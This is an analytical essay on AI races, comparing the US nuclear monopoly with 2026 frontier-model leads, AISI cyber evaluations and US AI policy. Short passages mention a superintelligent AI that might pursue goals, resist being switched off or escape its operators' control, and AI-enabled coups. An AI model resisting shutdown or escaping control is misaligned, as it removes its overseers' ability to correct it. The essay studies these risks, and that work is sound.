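The US also tried to bargain with its monopoly. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals made between July 1944 and June 1946 for controlling atomic energy. The most important American draft, the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, proposed an international authority that would be at the forefront of nuclear research so that it could recognise emerging threats. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

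Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch did so on 14 June 1946. He added two provisions that the report had deliberately left out. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes them as fixed penalties for violations, such as illegally owning a bomb, and a rule that no country could use its UN veto to escape them. The US would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge, but only once an adequate system of control existed.

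Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko made a counterproposal that put a ban on atomic weapons first. Each side asked the other to take the larger risk. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the US still had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required the US to give up its bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union wasn't building them.

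The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the Baruch Plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. In November, after American criticism, Stalin let him add international inspection to the Soviet proposal, but not on terms the US would accept. On 31 December the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, and the US Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as "a dead letter by early 1947".

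Better drafting might not have saved the plan. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his either.

The episode is the nearest historical precedent for Aschenbrenner's proposal that the US should get far ahead and then offer China a deal. In 1946 the American lead made the offer look like a trap to the Soviet Union, which could realistically hope to catch up if it refused. Aschenbrenner could reply that nobody could catch up with a country that had superintelligence, but this assumes that the lead would be decisive, which is the point in dispute.

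### Racing against a misjudged rival

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, and the fear of a German bomb was reasonable. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany soon controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the work shrank to research on reactors. German scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

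In November 1944, American investigators found strong evidence in captured papers in Strasbourg that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos once he learned this, but almost everyone else carried on. The US used the finished weapon against Japan, which had never been close to having one. Racing was sensible insurance in 1942. By the end of 1944 the original reason had gone, but the project had acquired other purposes and nobody in charge seriously considered stopping.

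The "missile gap" involved a similar mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence warned that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. By September 1961 satellite photographs had helped reduce the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had only a handful, and the US was far ahead.

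The US expanded its missile force anyway. Norris reports that the head of Strategic Air Command suggested to Kennedy that the US needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles. It eventually had 1,000 deployed at any one time. The Soviet Union responded with its own build-up, and by the early 1970s it had more intercontinental missiles than the US. The mistaken American belief in a missile gap probably contributed to that Soviet lead.

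These cases don't prove that China's AI programme is weaker than it looks. Intelligence estimates can also be too low, as they were before the Soviet atomic test. But a government that races because of a mistaken estimate can give its rival a reason to race.

### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

For many years after the Soviet test of 1949, the US still had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. This advantage lost much of its value because the Soviet Union could increasingly retaliate, first against American allies and later against American cities. If an AI leader's systems took away its rivals' ability to retaliate, it could be in something like the position the US held in 1945, and modern arsenals would make that position much stronger.

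That would require either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. Fearon (2025), in the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, thinks both unlikely. He complains that debates about superintelligence can turn into Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If an advocate can give AI any power that physics allows, no defence will ever be good enough, so he starts with what even a superintelligence would struggle to do.

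A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Suppose there are 200 such targets and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the chance of destroying them all is only 13 percent. Even at 99.9 percent per target, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one survives. In practice the attacker wouldn't know these probabilities, even with better intelligence, because nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy.

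The defender can also make the problem harder by deploying decoys, moving its weapons at random or hiding some of them in the sea. Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the US, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A cyberattack might disable a country's command system, but probably only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Countries can reduce the danger of such an attack by disconnecting their most important systems from outside networks.

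Fearon considers perfect missile defence even harder. The attacker can add decoys or use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. A country that no longer trusts its missiles can find other ways to deliver bombs, such as sending them by underwater drone or smuggling small devices across a border as traffickers do with drugs. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences.

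Rendall and colleagues object that a threat isn't necessarily improbable because it is hard to imagine. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason not to be certain. Superintelligence might discover a way to track submarines that nobody has imagined. But its owners would still have to build the sensors and weapons, then risk their cities on a system they had never used in war. Fearon's argument is strongest against the claim that a lead would give a government a reliable way to disarm its rival, but it is less reassuring about a reckless government that trusts its AI too much.

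Decoys, new submarines and secure communications can take years to put in place, and a rapid intelligence explosion might not leave that much time. A nuclear power that worries about this has good reason to start early. Fearon admits that the countermeasures could be costly and dangerous. For example, missiles that need no further contact after launch are harder to hack, but no one can recall them.

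If Fearon is right, even enormous economic growth wouldn't let an AI leader conquer a nuclear power. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker country can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a lead in AI could still bring dominance over some other countries, even if not over the main rival. AI could help the leader defeat a country without nuclear weapons, or seize territory that a nuclear power considers marginal. Fearon mentions that better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

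### Where the analogy breaks

In one respect, the US was in a stronger position in 1945 than any AI company is now. It had the bomb and the Soviet Union didn't, whereas the leading AI company's rivals have models that are somewhat worse. If four years of complete monopoly didn't let the US dictate to the Soviet Union, a few months' lead in models of the same general kind looks much less likely to bring dominance.

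However, a government can use AI in many situations where it would never use a nuclear weapon. The bomb was too destructive to be a credible response to most Soviet actions. AI can speed up research, run factories and break into computer networks. It could also give its owner economic leverage over countries that depend on it. The monopoly is therefore a better guide to whether a lead can force a nuclear power to submit than to whether it can bring influence more generally.

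The 170 weapons of 1949 also did nothing to help physicists design the hydrogen bomb. If AI speeds up AI research enough, an AI lead could widen in a way that the nuclear lead could not. This is the best reason to doubt that AI will repeat the history of the bomb.

The US could also build up its stockpile without worrying that the weapons themselves would act against it. Nuclear weapons can go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands, but they don't pursue goals or resist being switched off. A superintelligent AI might, so a country that raced to build one would have to worry about losing control of it even if it had no rivals left. Rendall and colleagues regard this loss of control as the one danger of an AI race that earlier arms races did not have.

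## Claude Mythos Preview and how long a lead lasts

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. No AI company has held a comparable monopoly, but in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the only known model with a capability obviously useful to spies and armies. OpenAI released a model with the same capability about two weeks later.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software first.

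### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has tested their hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic also made.

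The simulation is easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 and completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete. Ten attempts each are too few to rank similar models. If two equally good models had nine successes between them, chance would split those successes six to three or more unevenly about 37 percent of the time.

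Other evidence also suggests that Mythos Preview was ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 about three. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days later, so the gap between the two models was about three and a half months of ordinary progress. The estimate is rough, because the plausible range for Mythos Preview's lead over the trend is 3 to 13 months. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at an early version of Mythos, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

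Chinese companies took longer. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.) Moonshot was about to release Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Moonshot had taken just over three months to repeat what Mythos Preview did first, but its model was still far behind. In a separate test on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser, the best models achieved the most serious kind of attack on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

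GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, may have come closer. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Anthropic found that it produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put it about four months behind the leading American systems. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, puts the lag at six to seven months. A four-month lag would place GLM-5.3 level with the leading systems of April, when Mythos Preview appeared, while a lag of six or seven months would place it level with those of January or February. It is therefore unclear whether a Chinese model that anyone can download had caught up with Mythos Preview by the end of the summer.

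By December the most capable models had moved well beyond The Last Ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building a harder simulation, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours the first time AISI used it. GPT-6 Astra also solved it, and AISI had not yet tried the simulation on other companies' models.

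### What the lead was worth to Anthropic

The lead gave defenders a head start. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, which offered organisations up to $100 million in credits to search their own software for flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos.

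Some of that increase probably comes from higher spending rather than a better model. Earlier models could already find many flaws, and Epoch AI points out that nobody had previously spent so much on having a model search for them. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, received one report of a minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

Even so, finding flaws early may be the most lasting benefit of a short lead, because repairs remain in place after rivals catch up, at least on computers whose owners install the update. A government with sole access to such a model might instead have kept the flaws secret and used them for spying or sabotage. That could do a lot of damage in a few weeks, although rivals with similar models could later find and fix the same flaws.

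The lead also gave Anthropic some influence with governments, which depended on a private company for access to a model that could threaten their networks. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says governments wanted independent verification of what Mythos could do, and Anthropic gave AISI early access for this purpose.

But Anthropic remained subject to its own government. ProPakistani reported that in June the company released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then suspended access to both after a US government directive. On 16 June Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 four points ahead of every other model but listed it as "currently unavailable". The US government could keep Anthropic from selling the top-ranked model without having a better one, because it had authority over the company.

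Anthropic's temporary lead also gave it no power over its rivals. It could not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.5 or Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3.

### How often the lead changes hands

Hacking is only one skill. Epoch AI also combines the results of more than 50 tests into a measure of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

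On this index, Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, but none of its successors led for 100 days.

Counting models makes companies' leads look shorter than they are, because a company's new model can overtake its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then its o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Epoch also counts any improvement as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically significant. Globaia, a website that draws on Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of leading company since March 2023, or about one every three or four months.

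According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The US can therefore have a lasting lead, in that it always has the best model, even though China matches each model within about a year.

Open-weight models are a little closer to the frontier on this index. Epoch AI found that they trailed the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. In cybersecurity, though, the lag seems to have shrunk. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most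 of 2025. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

The estimated length of the lead depends on the tests used. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro across five fields and found it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise for the public ones. If so, the four-month figure is too low.

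### What four months is worth

How much worse the follower's model is depends on both the lag and how fast the frontier is rising. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 15 index points a year since April 2024, or about 1.25 points a month. At that rate, a model four months behind should score about 5 points lower.

According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain on its index roughly matched a doubling of METR's "time horizon" when the index launched. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. A follower four months behind would therefore manage tasks about half as long as the leader's.

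The gap Epoch measured between open and closed models was larger, at 8 points, which would take more than six months to close at the same pace. The two results differ because the four-month figure counts a follower as caught up once it is plausibly as good as an earlier leader, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the follower's estimated score has to be higher than the earlier leader's, the lag rises to six months. By the same rough conversion, an 8-point gap means the leader can manage tasks about three times as long.

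When progress speeds up, the gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Before April 2024 the index rose by only about 8 points a year, so a four-month lead amounted to fewer than 3 points.

A small gap can matter a great deal when a task has many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 equally difficult steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time finishes the attack only 3 percent of the time. At 96 percent per step it finishes 27 percent of the time, and at 98 percent it finishes more than half the time. Real models can often retry a step, so the effect is usually weaker, but a modest gain in reliability can still turn a model that almost never finishes a long task into one that often does.

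On the other hand, a large gap may not matter if the weaker model is good enough for the job. A model that finishes one attack in ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Trying again can also be cheap. AISI estimates that a full attempt at one of its simulations cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest of these models was also the weakest. Failed attempts would be riskier against a well-defended target, because each one might alert the defenders, so the better model's reliability would matter much more there.

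### Why followers catch up

GPT-5.5 appeared too soon after Mythos Preview for OpenAI to have copied it. OpenAI had evidently been working towards similar abilities at the same time, and better secrecy at Anthropic would not have prevented that. Companies with similar talent, data and chips are likely to reach similar results within months of one another.

Followers further back can save effort by learning from the leader. Chinese developers usually publish technical reports with their open-weight models, so a good idea at one company soon reaches the others, including those in the US. A follower can also use much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index to GPT-5's 150. Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative,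 but even if it were several times too high, Moonshot would still have used less.

Distillation from better models probably accounts for some of this. The Decoder suggested that it may also explain why Kimi K3 was relatively weak at hacking. One plausible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards that block much hacking work, so a company that copies their answers gets few good examples to learn from. A leader might therefore keep its advantage longer in a dangerous skill it withholds from customers than in ordinary programming, where customers see everything the model can do.

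Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they change jobs, and California, where most of the leading American companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. Meta had fallen well behind in 2025 when it set up a new laboratory and hired researchers from its rivals. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 155 on Epoch's index, less than 3 points below the leader at the time. Meta also has enormous data centres, so the hiring doesn't fully explain this result.

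Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can say how much theft has contributed, because thieves and victims both have reasons to keep quiet.

### What could make a lead last

Secrecy helps against copying, but it also makes leads hard to measure. Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, and it warns that companies don't always release their best ones. A company that kept a strong model for its own researchers could be much further ahead than Epoch's index shows. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview showed a marked improvement between two versions of the model, which outsiders without special access could not have seen.

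A model kept for internal use would extend a company's lead most if it sped up the company's own research. But once rivals had similar models, the leader would need more chips to stay ahead.

For this reason, computing power is probably the most lasting kind of lead. A rival can't download a data centre, and building one requires advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips also remain useful after a rival has matched a model, because their owner can use them to train the next model, run more experiments, or run more copies of the current one. They can also make an existing model more capable. AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance kept improving as it processed more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and expected further gains beyond that.

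More computing power doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch's speculative estimate of the computing power used to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, is about 86 times its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, yet Grok 4 scores slightly lower on the index. Moonshot had six more months of other people's discoveries to draw on. A large advantage in chips therefore won't stop a follower from reaching last year's level with much less computing power, but it can help the leader keep moving ahead and use its models on a scale the follower can't match.

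## America's AI Action Plan and the aim of dominance

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023. The US government has wanted to turn this lead into "dominance" since January 2025, though most of its announced measures concern selling, building and deregulating AI rather than having the best model.

### What the documents ask for

On 23 January 2025, three days after his inauguration, Trump signed the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order that made global AI dominance official policy. The order defines AI but not dominance. Trump had already revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which had required AI companies to report some safety information to the government. He now told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that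 hindered dominance. He also asked them for an action plan within 180 days.

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. At the front, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, his advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio compare the contest to the space race. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", they write in a passage quoted by The Hill, and will gain broad economic and military benefits. But an ecosystem includes chips, data centres, software and customers as well as models, so a country could have the largest one without having the best model.

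Many of the plan's measures serve this broader aim. The government wants to help companies export packages of American AI technology, and a group chaired by the Secretary of State will coordinate loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Other measures speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants. These also help companies develop the most capable models, because a company can use the same chips to train a new model or run an old one for customers.

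The chip controls bear more directly on the frontier, since they are meant to slow Chinese developers. Davis Polk's *America's AI Action Plan* describes new export controls on parts for chipmaking equipment and work on technology to verify chips' locations. Earlier controls had concentrated on complete machines. Officials also hope to speed up American developers by removing federal rules and discouraging states from passing their own. The government will test frontier models, but Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* predicts that this won't lead to new legal requirements at first. CAISI, the federal body that evaluates models, has no power to issue regulations.

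By June 2026 the government had become more worried about what frontier models could do to computer networks. A new order set up a voluntary scheme in which companies give officials a month to examine models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump attributes the American lead to the industry's talent and to his refusal to burden it with regulation. That month's White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security still has a section headed "Driving American AI Dominance".

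On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the full text, which gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one for now. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. The newspaper explains the change as an attempt to improve the technology's image, and cites a poll in which 71 percent of Americans wanted stricter guardrails.

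When American officials now say that the US leads the world in superintelligence, they therefore mean that it leads in the kind of AI that already exists. The order doesn't commit the US to building AI that far surpasses humans, but a foreign government could easily misread the order and might react as if the US had made that commitment.

A few days later, after six technology companies had signed a voluntary safety accord with him, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In the announcement, quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he told it to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. It must report within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027.

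The Force may recommend some new rules. Its charter raises the question of whether the law should make AI companies tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But the Force's report must also cover the dangers of excessive regulation, and the officials behind the Force expect industry to do most of the risk management. In November the Department of Justice announced its own task force to protect American leadership, partly by pursuing foreign states that misuse AI. That task force will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

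Trump repeated the message on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, which Xi Jinping chaired. He called the US "the world leader in superintelligence" and the technology "almost completely good", though he said people had to manage the bad elements carefully. He also opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). He spoke of leading rather than dominating, but he was addressing foreign leaders, so the wording is weak evidence of a softer aim.

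### How the race story reached Washington

The idea of an AI race with China is older than ChatGPT. Transformer dates American fears to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Its account draws on a forthcoming study that its reporter wrote with the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others.

American companies soon found that the rivalry helped them. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that if the US restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited China in calling for a larger Pentagon budget, and both won big contracts. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions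 of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that his claim was a sales pitch.

Other people promoted the idea because they took AGI seriously. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the controls, had studied risks to human survival at Oxford. The idea of a decisive strategic advantage spread after the release of ChatGPT, and by late 2024 the congressional commission on China was calling for a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

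Trump's advisers still talked about a race, but they lost interest in reaching AGI first. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". If he is right, a few months' lead at the frontier matters little, and the US has more to gain by selling its chips and software to as many countries as possible. Biden and Trump could therefore both talk about winning the race while pursuing nearly opposite policies on chip exports.

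Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race towards a decisive advantage "a dangerous fiction" because he thinks China's government isn't in that race and American talk of one might persuade it to join. The history of the idea doesn't show whether he is right, because a company can make money from a true claim and people on the other side of the argument have backers too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks, funded two of the research organisations that influenced Biden's chip policy, and under a new name it is now Transformer's main funder. Still, the history is a good reason to ask for evidence whenever somebody cites China to support a policy they already wanted. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the Action Plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

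### The case for staying ahead

The best case for American leadership is that Chinese dominance of the AI market could spread surveillance and censorship, even if no one conquers the world. AI can help a government watch its citizens, censor what they read and find dissidents, and Chinese officials already strictly control what AI systems may produce. If Chinese companies supplied most of the world's AI, other governments could buy the same tools of control, and people in many countries would get their information from models that Beijing had censored. Vice President JD Vance expressed the fear more dramatically when he warned that Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

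Like Aschenbrenner, former Biden AI adviser Ben Buchanan thinks the US should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. In *The Bitter Struggle*, which he co-wrote, and on the podcast described in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, he discusses how democracies can compete without giving up their values.

Chip controls are the most plausible way to protect such a lead, because computing power is the advantage rivals find hardest to copy. But the controls don't account for the whole gap, which Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also attributes to a lack of capital. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, whereas Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

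Critics reply that the controls push China to make its own chips and push its developers to get more out of the chips they have. Sacks would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips. The critics are partly right, and Arbel and Tokson agree that scarcity has made Chinese companies more efficient. But China would probably keep building up its own chip industry even if American sales resumed in full, because its government has lost access once and would expect to lose it again. In that case, selling the chips would help Chinese developers now without making China dependent on the US for long.

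The policy has also been inconsistent. The government let Nvidia and AMD sell chips they had designed for China in the same month it released the Action Plan, only months after introducing licensing restrictions, according to BusinessGhana's *Trump's AI Action Plan aims to block chip exports to China*. Controls that officials may lift for commercial reasons are a poor basis for a plan that needs years of reliable advantage.

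Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a more ambitious version of the same strategy in a 2024 essay that Transformer describes. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly and keep key chips from its rivals. It would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Those that refused would face a superior, AI-enhanced military.

A coalition would control more of the chip supply chain than a country acting alone, and its members could restrain one another. But the offer would require authoritarian leaders to give up power, which most would see as a threat to their survival. China and Russia could also rely on their nuclear weapons, so the coalition's superior military might not be able to compel either of them. A plan like this gives China a strong reason to race, because the Communist Party would lose power if China lost.

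### Whether the measures buy security

The Action Plan's claim about ecosystems is more convincing for hardware than for models. Arbel and Tokson note that AI models have few network effects, meaning a model doesn't become much more useful to one customer when others use it too. Many businesses can switch models to get a better price. A country that has built American data centres and trained its engineers to use them would find it harder to switch. That could give the US steady income, some say over technical standards and leverage in a dispute. This influence would be useful but well short of dominance over China, which would be building its own data centres.

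Supporters of deregulation cite the race more often than supporters of any other part of the programme. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year Senator Ted Cruz argued that the US would beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with European-style rules.

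*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, leaves aside whether AI is really a race and asks whether giving up regulation would help a country win one. He rejects all three assumptions that this strategy depends on: that speed brings a lasting lead, that regulation seriously slows developers down, and that a faster but less regulated country ends up safer.

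He overstates the first point. He says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But two models can score within two percent of each other on a test while one is months behind. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, so the American lead is short but has persisted.

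His second point matters more, because even a lasting lead wouldn't justify deregulation if deregulation did little to produce it. American companies also led for the nearly fifteen months that Biden's order was in force, which makes it hard to credit the lead to Trump's refusal to regulate. This doesn't prove that strict rules would be harmless, since the order imposed only light duties.

Abiri also cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness, and he says that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". That overstates the role of standards, since cheaper batteries and public subsidies also helped both carmakers. Cars also aren't a close guide to AI, where the whole American lead may be seven months. The effect on competitiveness depends on the rule. A company can report a security breach without delaying its next model. If the US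 held back every new model for a year and China did not, the American lead in released models would disappear.

Abiri's third and strongest point is that safeguards protect the country that adopts them even if no other country does. If an American model helped a terrorist make a biological weapon, America's lead over China would do little to help the victims. He expects the damage from deregulation to begin with hacking and disinformation, then to include easier access to biological weapons and eventually AGI that nobody can control. A defender of deregulation could answer that American safeguards don't protect Americans from a dangerous Chinese model. That is true, but removing the safeguards would help only if it made American defences much better.

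Arbel and Tokson think that without a race, developers would still compete but would spend more time on testing, if only to avoid lawsuits. A race either pressures them to skip testing or gives them an excuse to. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt more AI, he asked them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may be right about a program that sorts supply requests, but the same rule would be reckless for a system that could start a war or escape its operators' control.

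The race can also weaken safeguards in the rival country. In what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan appeared. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but officials in Beijing would understandably be reluctant to slow down after reading that line.

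A lead still has value. Arbel and Tokson want the US to lead by offering the most capable, safest and most reliable AI, and to build up its chip design, data centres and electricity supply. This approach would fit the Action Plan's export aims quite well, since foreign buyers also want systems they can trust.

### Power inside the winning country

The argument from democratic values depends on the US remaining a democracy after it has won. A large lead could make that less likely. People who want to seize power illegally have usually needed the help of thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems did most of this work, the person who controlled them would need far less help. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in its work on AI-enabled coups that a decisive lead threatens the winner's own citizens.

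The danger grows with the size of the lead because AI systems that put a government ahead of foreign rivals can also put it ahead of everyone at home. Courts, legislators, journalists and opposition parties would have to check a government whose systems were far better than any they could use. If the government relied on a private company for those systems, the company's executives could gain the same kind of power.

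In its June 2026 fact sheet on AI in national security, the White House promises to protect civil liberties and describes a chain of command from the American people through the president to the armed forces, with commanders accountable for how they use AI. A clear chain of command helps when a junior officer misuses a system, and it helps establish who is responsible for a mistake, but it doesn't help if the order to break the law comes from the top. A human officer can refuse such an order, so AI systems that replace officers would need to refuse it too, and somebody outside the chain of command would need to check that they do.

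Competition is a safeguard against concentrated power for now. Several American companies have frontier models, and many people inside and outside government can use similar systems. A secret national project like the one the congressional commission proposed would remove much of this safeguard, although it might better protect the technology from foreign spies. Anyone who wants democracies to win by a wide margin therefore faces an awkward choice, because the concentration of effort that would most increase the lead over China would also concentrate power the most within the United States.

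An American victory could still be better than a Chinese one. The US has elections, independent courts and a free press, which give its citizens some chance of resisting a government that abuses AI. But this advantage lasts only if those institutions survive, so anyone who wants the US to win because of its democratic values should want stronger limits on its government and companies before its lead grows.

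### Whether a government would spend its lead on safety

In the second half of Buchanan's strategy, the leader slows down. With an average lead of seven months, the US could spend six months on safety work and still be slightly ahead. But the lead has at times been only four months, which is too short for such a pause, and officials would have to decide without knowing exactly how long their lead was.

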